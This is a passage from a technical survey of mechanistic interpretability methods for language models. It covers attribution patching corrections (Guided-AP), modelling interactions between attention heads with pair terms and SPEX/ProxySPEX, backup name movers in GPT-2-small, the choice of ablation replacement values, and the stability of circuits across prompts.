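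Erramilli's refusal experiment in Qwen-2.5-7B shows when to stop adding terms. He intervened along one direction in each of eight layers and fitted an additive map with scale corrections at two strengths. The map reached an R² of 0.983 at a third strength, on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts. Adding all 28 pair terms made the average error 0.3% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.6% larger to 5.7% smaller. The rule therefore favours the additive map, although the interval includes improvements slightly above 5%, the threshold Erramilli had set in advance for a worthwhile gain.

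### Guided-AP on a single prompt

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Guided-AP, which adds a number to the estimates, whereas a gain multiplies every estimate by the same number. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so measuring a few can improve the estimates for the rest.

The single-prompt procedure gives each MLP layer a budget of 256 real patches:

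1. Estimate the effect of every neuron from the gradient.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group.
3. Take the median error of these 64 neurons.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the measured effects where they exist, and add the median error to all other estimates.

The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the map worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The median also worked better than the mean, which a few large errors can distort.

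The main baseline used the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error relative to this baseline by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons.

These percentages are relative to an error that was already small. The following results are for IOI on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

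| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| One-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The gradient alone was within 1.5% of the total. Both Guided-AP and the simpler alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the shift adds little for an analyst who only wants a short list. It is more useful to someone who needs accurate values for thousands of small effects.

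The table shows that patching all 14,336 neurons took less time than applying the five-step HVP correction to 256 of them. In a separate test on attention heads, one HVP took as long as about 15 patches. Part of this gap arises because the researchers ran patches in batches of 16 and HVPs one at a time. Still, the timings suggest that an analyst who can patch components should usually do so before calculating second derivatives.

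How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. Bringing the average error below 1% on Gemma IOI would require patching the 2,416 neurons with the largest estimates, which takes 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. For subject–verb agreement, patching 32 neurons is enough and takes a third as long as Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP's own error is 1.20%, which is above the 1% target.

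Rounding errors also matter when effects are this small. Every measured effect is a difference from the same clean readout, so a rounding error in that readout shifts them all. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the true effects with a more precise readout, the improvement on Gemma IOI fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. It recovered to 16.3% when they also used the more precise readout for the patches in Guided-AP. Most of the shared error is therefore not caused by rounding, but the analyst needs precise readouts to correct it.

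### Guided-AP on many prompts

The gradient can also consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate the same head across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could learn these errors in advance on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 real patches across 50 calibration prompts, choosing heads with large gradient estimates, and then used the results in two ways on 100 new prompts.

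Patches on calibration prompts can correct the gradient estimate of a head's average effect on new prompts. The analyst averages the gradient estimates over the new prompts and adds the head's average error from the calibration prompts. This requires no new patches. On factual completion, it cut the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. The patches covered only 13% of the heads in the first model and 18% in the second, so a small share of heads must account for most of the error.

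On IOI, the same correction made the averages 5% worse in Qwen3-8B and 52% worse in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues link the larger failure to how they chose the patches. For example, a head's error might be −0.5 on the 10% of prompts where its gradient estimate is large and +0.1 on the others. Its average error would be +0.04, but an analyst who patched it only when the estimate was large would find −0.5. Adding −0.5 to the average estimate would make it far worse. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size, and choosing patches for their large estimates doesn't guarantee either. Choosing prompts at random for each head would remove this bias, but it would use many patches on heads that hardly matter.

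The calibration results can also help the analyst decide which heads to patch on each new prompt. The analyst needs to predict the size of each head's error regardless of sign, because a head whose errors alternate between +1 and −1 has an average error of zero but still needs checking. Zhang and colleagues predicted this size from the gradient estimate and the head's past errors. They compared this method with patching the heads that had the largest gradient estimates, giving both the same total compute over a projected 10,000 prompts. With 16 patches per prompt, their method lowered the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by 20% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B, because the heads with the largest estimates already tended to have the largest errors.

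Calibration is also worthwhile only over many prompts. The projected threshold is about 500 to 2,700 prompts where the correction of averages helps, and 1,900 to 24,000 where learned selection helps with 16 patches per prompt. Zhang and Wang's tests of the HVP correction used 35 to 280 prompts per task. In studies of that size, the analyst would do better to patch more heads directly instead of calibrating.

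## What if components matter only in combination?

In a simpler version of the example with two heads that can each supply "Bob", removing either head alone leaves the Bob–Alice margin unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 2. The drop is 2a₁a₂, where a₁ and a₂ again run from 0 (head intact) to 1 (head removed).

| Heads removed | Drop if the heads back each other up | Drop if neither head does anything |
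|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing one head at a time gives readings of zero whether the two heads back each other up or do nothing. Testing more prompts only measures those zeros more precisely. Partially changing one head doesn't help either, because 2a₁a₂ is zero whenever the other is intact, and the gradient is zero for both heads for the same reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result: a backup head that is completely dormant in the intact network can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant head, so no score calculated from those quantities can tell them apart.

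Tests on single heads can still detect the redundancy if the analyst runs a second prompt, which has a different answer, and copies in one activation from the original run. This is called denoising. Noising is the reverse, copying an activation from the second prompt into the original run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares the two using logic gates. Heads that back each other up form an OR gate, since either is enough to produce the answer. Noising misses this gate, but denoising detects it because restoring either head restores the answer. An AND gate needs both heads, so only noising detects it. Both procedures work when effects simply add.

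*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the noising and denoising results equals the interaction between the patched head and everything that bypasses it. In the two-head example, noising gives each head an effect of 0 and denoising gives it an effect of 2. The difference can also be large in real models. On one version of the IOI task in GPT-2 medium, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15. But the difference doesn't show which components a head interacts with, because it combines the head's interactions into one number.

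### A column for every pair

To find the partners, the analyst needs masks that change several heads and an equation with a term for their joint effect. For two heads, the equation becomes

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₁a₂x₁₂ + w.

The product a₁a₂ is 1 only when the mask removes both heads, so x₁₂ is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₁₂ is 2. The equation is still linear in the unknowns, so the analyst can use least squares, Lasso or orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) as before. Erramilli calls adding the product term "lifting".

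Lifting also shows why small interventions can hide interactions. In the response divided by ε, the pair coefficient is approximately ε times the Hessian entry for the two components, so it shrinks as the intervention gets smaller, while the single effects stay the same size.

The new columns need suitable masks. If every mask removes both heads or neither, the product column is identical to both single-head columns, so a drop of 2 could come from head 1, head 2 or their interaction, an ambiguity called aliasing.

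Masks that distinguish two heads from each other can still fail to distinguish one head's effect from the interaction between them. Suppose the analyst removes head 2 alone, both heads, or neither, but never head 1 alone. The columns for heads 1 and 2 differ, but a₁a₂ equals a₁ in every mask, so an effect of head 1 looks the same as an interaction. The recovery guarantee for single effects therefore doesn't apply once pair columns are added, and the analyst has to check those columns separately.

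Masks that remove few heads can also leave most pairs untested. Bair and colleagues used 100 masks that each removed about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Each mask contained about 190 pairs, so together the masks could cover at most about 19,000 of the 523,776 pairs, or under 4%. The product columns for all the other pairs would contain only zeros. This didn't affect their additive map, but they could not have used the same data to search for interactions.

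Masks that remove a random half of the components remove both members of any given pair about a quarter of the time. If the analyst also codes each entry as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, the columns for single components and for products are uncorrelated on average. This is close to ideal mathematically, but removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads, 512 in all, would probably leave no working model to measure. Dense masks are easier to use when the analyst searches only a few layers.

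### A test with planted interactions

Erramilli tested the method on the artificial system in which gains had failed to correct the gradient map. Its 64 components give 2,080 terms, 64 for single components and 2,016 for pairs. Only the four planted effects, two single and two paired, were nonzero. In one pair, neither component had an effect alone, while the other pair simulated redundancy.

With 256 low-noise masks at ε = 8, OMP with pair terms predicted the effects of held-out masks almost perfectly. Single-component patching and OMP with only the 64 single terms stayed below an R² of 0.5, as the gradient maps had.

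Erramilli then looked for the smallest number of masks that gave an R² of at least 0.95 and recovered at least 99% of the planted pairs. This took 64 masks at ε = 5 and 72 at ε = 8, compared with 2,016 probes to test every pair directly. The rule k·log(N/k), with k = 4 and N = 2,080, gives about 25, so the search needed almost three times as many. If 100 terms mattered instead of four, the rule would give about 300, and at the same multiple the search would need roughly 800 masks. Most of the saving therefore comes from planting so few terms.

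With access to gradients, the same accuracy took one backward pass plus 12 Hessian-vector products (HVPs) at ε = 5, or 24 at ε = 8. An HVP returns a number for every component, while a mask returns only one, so the method should need fewer HVPs than masks. The test also suited HVPs because the planted response was exactly quadratic. Its curvature was the same everywhere, so Erramilli could convert a local measurement into the effect of a large change by multiplying by ε. In a language model, the curvature can vary over the course of a large change.

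Finding the right pairs was easier than predicting their effects. HVPs without the gradient's single effects identified the correct pairs, but their R² was only 0.36 at ε = 5 and 0.60 at ε = 8. With the forward-only method, noise made predictions inaccurate before it prevented the pairs from being found. With 96 masks at ε = 5, OMP predicted responses well up to a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and found the pairs up to 0.05. At ε = 8, the limits were 0.05 for prediction and 0.2 for finding the pairs. An analyst who only wants to know which components to study together can therefore use noisier data than one who needs the size of the effect.

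Erramilli also added a component that had no effect but changed together with a real one in every fitting mask. The fitting data could not show which of the two was responsible, but new masks that changed them independently could. He did not test the harder case in which a false pair matches a true pair. He also assumed that the correct components were among the 64 and that no effect involved three or more of them.

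### Finding interactions without listing them

A set of 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many for a regression with a column for each. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to search for important combinations without listing them all. Its components are mostly parts of an input, such as words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the positive meaning depends on "never" and "fails" together. Methods that score words separately give both a positive score, although "fails" is not positive on its own.

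SPEX codes each mask entry as +1 or −1 and writes the response as a sum of terms, one for each subset of inputs. A term is a coefficient multiplied by the mask entries of the inputs in its subset. These numbers are called Fourier coefficients, and SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It finds them in four steps:

1. It runs a structured block of 256 masks, from which it calculates 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of many subsets. If large coefficients are rare, many totals contain only one.
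2. It repeats the block with certain inputs switched, so that masks that kept those inputs now hide them and vice versa. A total with one large coefficient changes sign if the switched inputs include an odd number of the inputs in its subset. For "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged.
3. It uses the pattern of signs to identify the subset. An error-correcting code, of the kind that protects digital messages from transmission errors, determines which inputs to switch.
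4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other totals, which can reveal more, and continues until it finds no others.

SPEX thus creates aliases by design, in a pattern it can undo. With the published settings, it uses three such blocks and about 5·log₂(n) switches for each, which comes to roughly 38,000 model runs for 1,000 inputs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of inputs had a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually did too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets formed by leaving one input out of an important combination were also important. ProxySPEX therefore collects responses to random masks and fits boosted decision trees to them, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees add one input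 at a time, so they can build a combination from its parts. It then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in these tasks.

This search can find two heads that have no effect alone if each mask removes many heads. When the masks remove a random half of the heads, half of the masks that remove head 1 also remove head 2. In the 2a₁a₂ example, the average drop is then 1 when head 1 is removed and 0 when it is intact, so the trees have a single effect to start from. If each mask removes only 2% of the heads, this difference falls to 0.04 and is easily lost in noise. Dense masks can therefore reveal redundancy even when the analyst fits only single effects, although the additive map won't show which heads are partners.

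ProxySPEX works less well when a combination matters but its parts don't. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated function with ten five-way terms and no smaller ones.

### Do these methods work on attention heads?

All the SPEX experiments concern inputs (words, sentences and image patches). The main ProxySPEX results do too, including the tenfold reduction in runs. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched three groups of three layers separately, with 96 heads in each group, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 US history questions.

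For each group, the researchers used 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. They then used the map to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. At every level of pruning, choices based on ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those based on an additive Lasso map, so the interactions seem useful for deciding which heads to remove. But 96 heads have only 4,656 single and pair terms, so probing all of them would have taken fewer than 5,000 masks. Those probes would have measured removals from the intact model, though, instead of from a model missing half of these heads.

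The researchers also found that interactions within layers accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. Their procedure may have created some of these interactions, because after removing heads, they scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. The effect of removing one head therefore depended on how many others were missing, even if the heads were otherwise independent.

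Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own additive search for maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They couldn't run 5,000 evaluations, so they ran ProxySPEX with 500 and searched only layers 14 to 16. The losses below, in percentage points, come from removing the top five heads each search found.

| Search | Evaluations | Heads searched | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
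| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Additive | 300 | 1,024 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Additive | 100 | 1,024 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The additive search did about as well with fewer evaluations while covering more than ten times as many heads. ProxySPEX was handicapped by having a tenth of its original budget, but helped by the inclusion of both dominant maths heads among the 96 heads. Those two heads account for most of the loss, so estimating interactions adds little on this task. The result supports additive search when removing a few heads does obvious damage, but doesn't show that it would work when backups hide the important heads.

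### Three groups of heads in GPT-2-small

The IOI task includes such backups. Erramilli studied 13 heads that earlier researchers had sorted into three groups:

- Three primary name movers copy the correct name, "Bob", to the output.
- Eight backup name movers can do the same job and matter most when the primary heads are missing.
- Two negative name movers lower the scores of names that earlier heads have started to copy.

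On the original sentence template, removing the primary heads lowered the Bob–Alice margin by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects added, removing both groups would lower it by 0.813. The measured drop was 1.869, so the interaction between the groups accounts for about 1.06. If Bob initially led by 1.5, an additive drop would leave him ahead by about 0.7, but the measured drop would put Alice ahead by about 0.4.

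Gong and colleagues independently found the same pattern. Removing the three primary heads changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects, compared with 2.3 times in Erramilli's measurements.

Erramilli repeated the group removals on eight versions of the task, combining four wordings with two orders of the names, with 128 pairs of names. For mean ablation, he used each head's average on the same template. The table gives the average interactions in logits, with 95% intervals in brackets where available.

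| Groups removed | Interaction with mean ablation | Interaction with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and negative | 1.83 (1.57 to 2.08) | 1.68 (1.47 to 1.89) |
| Primary and backup | about 1.08 | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.56) |
| Backup and negative | about 0.5 | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| All three, after subtracting single and pair terms | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.44) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.79) |

The largest interaction was between the primary and negative heads. With mean ablation, removing the negative heads alone raised the margin by 2.270, because they had been lowering the score for "Bob". Removing the primary heads alone lowered the margin by 0.304. The two effects add up to a rise of 1.966, but removing both groups together raised the margin by only 0.136. Once the primary heads stop promoting "Bob", the negative heads have much less to suppress, so removing them raises the margin much less.

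The order of the three pair interactions was the same in all eight versions and with both kinds of ablation. But pairs don't explain everything, since with zero ablation the three-way remainder was larger than the interaction between the backup and negative heads. The zero-ablation figures also imply that removing the primary heads alone raised the margin slightly, by about 0.1, so an analyst who tested only that group could wrongly conclude that the heads that write the correct answer were useless.

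Interactions can also make a larger intervention less damaging than a smaller one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2-small with their values from a prompt containing different names. This lowered the margin by 3.68, compared with about 4.7 when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit. So when the circuit's heads had already been replaced, replacing the other 118 raised the margin by about 1.

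### Why do two tests rank the interactions differently?

Removing whole groups shows what happens in extreme cases. To see which interactions between groups help predict the effects of ordinary masks, Erramilli measured 240 masks that removed varying numbers of the 13 heads, using 256 pairs of names and one sentence template. He started with a model in which each group has its own effect, which can depend on how many of its heads are removed. He then added terms that multiply the share of heads removed from one group by the share removed from another, and tested the predictions on masks not used for fitting.

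| Terms in the model | Average absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Adding primary × backup | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Adding primary × negative | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Adding backup × negative | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Adding all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Adding the primary–negative term cut the error by a third, while adding the primary–backup term hardly changed it. But when Erramilli removed whole groups, the primary–negative interaction was only about 1.7 times as large as the primary–backup interaction.

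The difference depends on how often the masks come close to removing a whole group. If each head has a 50% chance of removal, a quarter of the masks will remove both negative heads, but only one in 256 will remove all eight backups. Most masks will remove about half the backups. Since this share varies little, the separate group effects can account for most of the primary–backup interaction without a product term.

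If each interaction grows in proportion to the product of the shares removed, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the unexplained part at about 0.06 for the primary and backup heads and 0.19 for the primary and negative heads. The primary–negative interaction therefore accounts for about 11 times as much unexplained variance. Erramilli used a different mix of masks, with extra ones that removed at least two primary heads, and his R² gains differed by a factor of about six.

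Both rankings are valid, and which one to use depends on the analyst's question. An analyst who wants to know whether the model has a fallback when the primary heads fail should look at full-group removals, where the backups clearly matter. An analyst who wants to predict partial edits should first include the primary–negative term. The prediction test supports that choice only for masks like Erramilli's and on one sentence template.

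Both tests treat the groups as units, so they don't identify the individual heads behind an interaction. The 13 heads form 78 pairs, and 240 masks could in principle be enough to estimate each pair's interaction separately, but Erramilli fitted only the three group products.

### Finding backups that nobody has labelled

In most models, no one has sorted the heads into groups. Gong and colleagues address part of this problem with a method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst supplies a set of primary heads and measures the effect of removing each of the other heads, first with the primary heads in place and then with them removed. The heads whose effects grow the most are the most likely backups. CoAx measures the change in the model's whole output distribution, so the analyst doesn't need to specify the correct answer.

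In GPT-2-small, the three primary heads leave 141 candidates. Each candidate needs two masks of its own, and all candidates share two more, the intact run and the run without the primary heads, for a total of 284 masks. The change in a candidate's effect is the sum of every interaction that links it to the primary heads, which here means seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. CoAx gets this sum without measuring each term separately, but the analyst can't tell from it which primary head a candidate replaces.

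Gong and colleagues scored the rankings by the probability that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. CoAx scored 0.941. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665, and the best that used only the network without its primary heads scored 0.767. To check that the backups were responding to the loss of these particular heads, they also removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the score fell to 0.40 on average.

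These results are strong evidence that conditioning on the primary heads reveals the backups. The known backups are a favourable test, though, because earlier researchers had identified them by a similar comparison, from how their direct contributions to the answer changed when the primary heads were missing. Gong and colleagues found more direct support in a separate intervention. When they removed the primary heads and held the selected heads at their normal outputs, so that the selected heads couldn't compensate, the margin fell sharply.

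CoAx's main limitation is that the analyst must already know the primary heads. If these heads have strong backups, their individual effects may be small in the intact network, so a search that tests one head at a time might miss them. The analyst could then start with masks that remove many heads and use CoAx once some candidates emerge.

### When addition is enough

Some results that look like interactions are consistent with simple addition. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that contradicted what the models had learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the prediction, no single head's removal was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

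This could happen because the heads' effects simply add up, even if the heads don't compensate for one another. Single removals still lowered the remembered answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Suppose the margin is 5 and each of 21 heads independently contributes 0.3. Removing one head leaves a margin of 4.7 and the same answer, while removing all of them lowers the margin by 6.3 and changes the answer. To distinguish the two explanations, the analyst has to compare the joint drop in the margin with the sum of the single drops.

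In the refusal experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli found little need for interactions. Each of the eight directions ran from the model's average activation on benign prompts to its average on harmful ones. The test prompts included harmful requests and safe questions that sounded dangerous. Erramilli fitted the maps at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them at 0.75.

| Map | Fitted numbers | Average absolute error | R² |
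|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with scale corrections | 20 | 0.003790 | 0.9829 |
| With all 28 pair terms | 48 | 0.003801 | 0.9835 |

The pair terms made the average absolute error slightly worse and R² slightly better. Less than 2% of the variation was left to explain, so they could improve the predictions only slightly.

This doesn't show that the maps are equally good. The 95% interval for the change in error extends just past the 5% reduction that Erramilli considered worthwhile, so a small but worthwhile improvement is still possible. To show practical equivalence by that standard, the whole interval would have to lie within 5% of zero.

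The result also doesn't rule out interactions between the layers. The test strength lay between the two strengths used for fitting, and stronger changes could produce larger interactions. Shifting activations along eight directions is very different from removing heads that can replace one another. The contrast with GPT-2-small can't show whether larger models are more additive, because the components, interventions and readout changed along with the model.

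## How far does the map depend on the analyst's choices?

Two analysts can measure the same network without error and still get different maps if they divide it into different components, replace activations with different values, or average over different prompts. The size of the intervention can also change the map, as the two-head example showed.

### One program, two bases

To isolate the effect of the basis, an analyst needs a network whose computation is already known. Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers and labels the residual-stream coordinates that hold each program variable. He compiled two programs that detect "A followed by B" in sequences of the letters A, B and C. One stores the answer as a number and the other as true or false. He also compiled a control program that reports a property of the current letter only.

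Erramilli then predicted each program's result from its variables, without intervening, at 1,215 positions in 243 sequences. The native basis contained every variable, including the finished detector. The restricted basis contained only the variables available before the program combines the letters, such as "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B".

The control was additive in both bases, with an R² of 1.0. The detectors were additive in the native basis, where one coordinate already holds the answer, but in the restricted basis additive features explained only about half the variance. Adding pair terms brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit selected the correct pair, "previous letter is A" times "current letter is B".

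The figure of one half follows from how often the letters occur. Let p be 1 when the previous letter is A, let q be 1 when the current letter is B, and let each be 0 otherwise. The detector's output is pq. If the letters are independent and equally common, the best additive prediction is p/3 + q/3 − 1/9.

| Previous letter is A | Current letter is B | Share of positions | Detector | Additive prediction |
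|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Yes | No | 2/9 | 0 | 0.22 |
| No | Yes | 2/9 | 0 | 0.22 |
| No | No | 4/9 | 0 | −0.11 |

These predictions leave exactly half of the variance unexplained. If each condition held for 90% of inputs, the additive fit would reach an R² of 0.95 with the same program and basis. So whether a computation looks additive depends on the inputs as well as the basis.

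Both bases are valid. Whether components interact depends on which components the analyst chose, and a different basis might contain a single coordinate that has the same effect as a pair. In a trained model, however, no compiler labels that coordinate.

### Does the output use the detector?

A variable can be predictable without influencing the output. Erramilli therefore erased the detector's coordinates from the final residual stream, just before the readout, then wrote back a reconstruction from the restricted basis. Erasing them lowered the R² for the program's output from 1.00 to about −0.05 in the numeric version and −0.51 in the true/false version. Writing back the additive reconstruction raised it to only about 0.55 in both, while the reconstruction with pair terms restored it to 1.00.

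This write-back test also showed that the additive reconstruction's R² of 0.93 on the true/false coordinates was misleading. The pattern is absent at most positions, and the reconstruction mainly got those right while missing the rare positions that matter to the output.

The test shows that the readout uses the detector, but nothing about the layers before the readout. Erramilli made the edit after the last layer, so no attention head or MLP block processed the reconstruction. If he had written it into an earlier layer, later components might have handled it differently from the original. The finding is also unsurprising, because the program was designed so that its output depends on the detector. It is mainly useful as a check on the method, which the analyst could then try on a model without labels.

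### What should replace the activation?

The R² of −0.51 suggests that erasing the detector did more than remove information. Erramilli attributes this to the readout getting an input it would never otherwise receive. The true/false program has one coordinate for "true" and another for "false", and exactly one of them is normally on, but erasing the detector sets both to zero.

Suppose the readout subtracts the "false" coordinate from the "true" one, giving 1 when the pattern is present and −1 when it isn't. If the pattern occurs at one position in nine, the average output is −0.78. Setting both coordinates to zero gives 0 everywhere, for an R² of −1.53. Replacing them with their averages, 1/9 and 8/9, gives −0.78 everywhere, for an R² of 0. Both replacements remove all information about the letters, so the lower R² from zeroing comes from the replacement value.

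The same problem can affect a single activation. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, and the network adds this number directly to its readout. Only the difference between 4 and 6 carries information about the prompt.

| Replacement | Value used | Average squared change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 26 |
| Resample ablation | The value from a random prompt | 2 |
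| Mean ablation | 5 | 1 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage, here 5 | 1 |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last of these methods. The paper distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, the method uses gradient descent to search for the constant that brings the altered model's predictions closest to the original ones.

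No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average over many constants, and the best constant can't do more damage than that average. Any damage beyond that of the best constant therefore comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, using the IOI task. They included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a copy of the prompt with different names.

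| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation exaggerated the unavoidable damage about ninefold and mean ablation about threefold. Except with zero ablation, the rankings differed less than the effect sizes. An analyst who only wants a short list of heads can probably use mean ablation, but one who reports effect sizes has to say which replacement they used. Switching between zero and mean ablation did not change the order of the IOI group interactions.

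Optimal ablation can't always replace the other methods. It measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, so it can't distinguish a head that raises the Bob–Alice margin from one that lowers it. It also requires gradients and a separate search for every component, and the best constant can change with the set of prompts.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities in an additive network. Let α be a component's activity on the prompt under study, let α′ be its activity on the prompt that supplies the patch, and let β be the rate at which the activity changes the score. Then

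change from patching = β(α′ − α),

change from ablation = −βα.

Patching measures the contrast between the two prompts, and ablation measures the component's level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

In an example adapted from Khemais's proof, two components each contribute −0.5 to the score on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The network answers "yes" when the total is positive and "no" when it is negative.

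| Intervention on the first prompt | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | No |
| Patch one component | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate one component | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |

Patching either component adds 1.5 to the score and changes the answer, while ablating either adds only 0.5 and leaves the answer the same. An analyst who only patches will conclude that each component controls the answer, and one who only ablates will conclude that neither is needed. Ablation can also have the larger effect. If a component contributes 3 on both prompts, patching it doesn't change the score, but ablating it lowers the score by 3.

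The formulas are special cases of β(r − α), where the replacement value r is 0 for zero ablation, the average for mean ablation and α′ for patching. In an additive network, an analyst who knows β and the activations could therefore convert a map from one convention to another without new measurements.

The theorem assumes that effects are additive and that no component reacts when another changes, which isn't true of real networks. Khemais looked for the same disagreement in small transformers trained to look up a key, which the prompt gave either directly or in coded form. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of 20 pairs. Ablating the weights at the same site left 57% of the answers in the affected format correct. This agrees with the theorem, but the evidence comes from a single site and a small sample.

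In another of these networks, the effect of deleting one head depended on what else was deleted, so no single number could describe the head's importance. Deleting only the head made the network decode keys that needed no decoding on 93% of direct prompts. Deleting the MLP block in the same layer as well restored accuracy on direct prompts to 99.7%, but the network then failed to decode 97.7% of the coded keys.

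### Which prompts go into the average?

Suppose head 1 raises the correct answer's margin by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, while head 2 raises it by 0.5 on both.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average map shows no effect for head 1, although head 1's effect is four times as large as head 2's on each prompt. Averaging absolute effects would rank head 1 first, but it would discard the signs and count random error as effect. Reporting the spread alongside the average avoids both problems.

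Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched the edges of GPT-2-small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half of its mean. For such an edge, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the effects follow a bell curve, only about 2% of prompts give an effect of the opposite sign, so it seems unusual for positive and negative effects to cancel completely in the average. Gradient estimates were less consistent, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

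The circuits built from these estimates varied considerably. Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, which applies attribution patching to edges and averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they repeatedly resampled the same prompts, the average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Small changes in an edge's score can alter the circuit because each edge is either included or left out. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

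Changing the settings could matter more than changing the prompts. On a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a later year, one version of EAP-IG replaced activations with their mean, summed the scores and produced a circuit of 28 edges. Another replaced them with activations from a second prompt, took the median score and produced a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

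The published sizes and overlaps also show that the replacement value changed how many edges the method selected, while taking the median changed which ones. With second-prompt activations but summed scores, the circuit had 16 edges, all of them among the original 28. Circuits for IOI also differed, but none matched the model on more than 31% of prompts, so their differences reveal little about how the model does the task.

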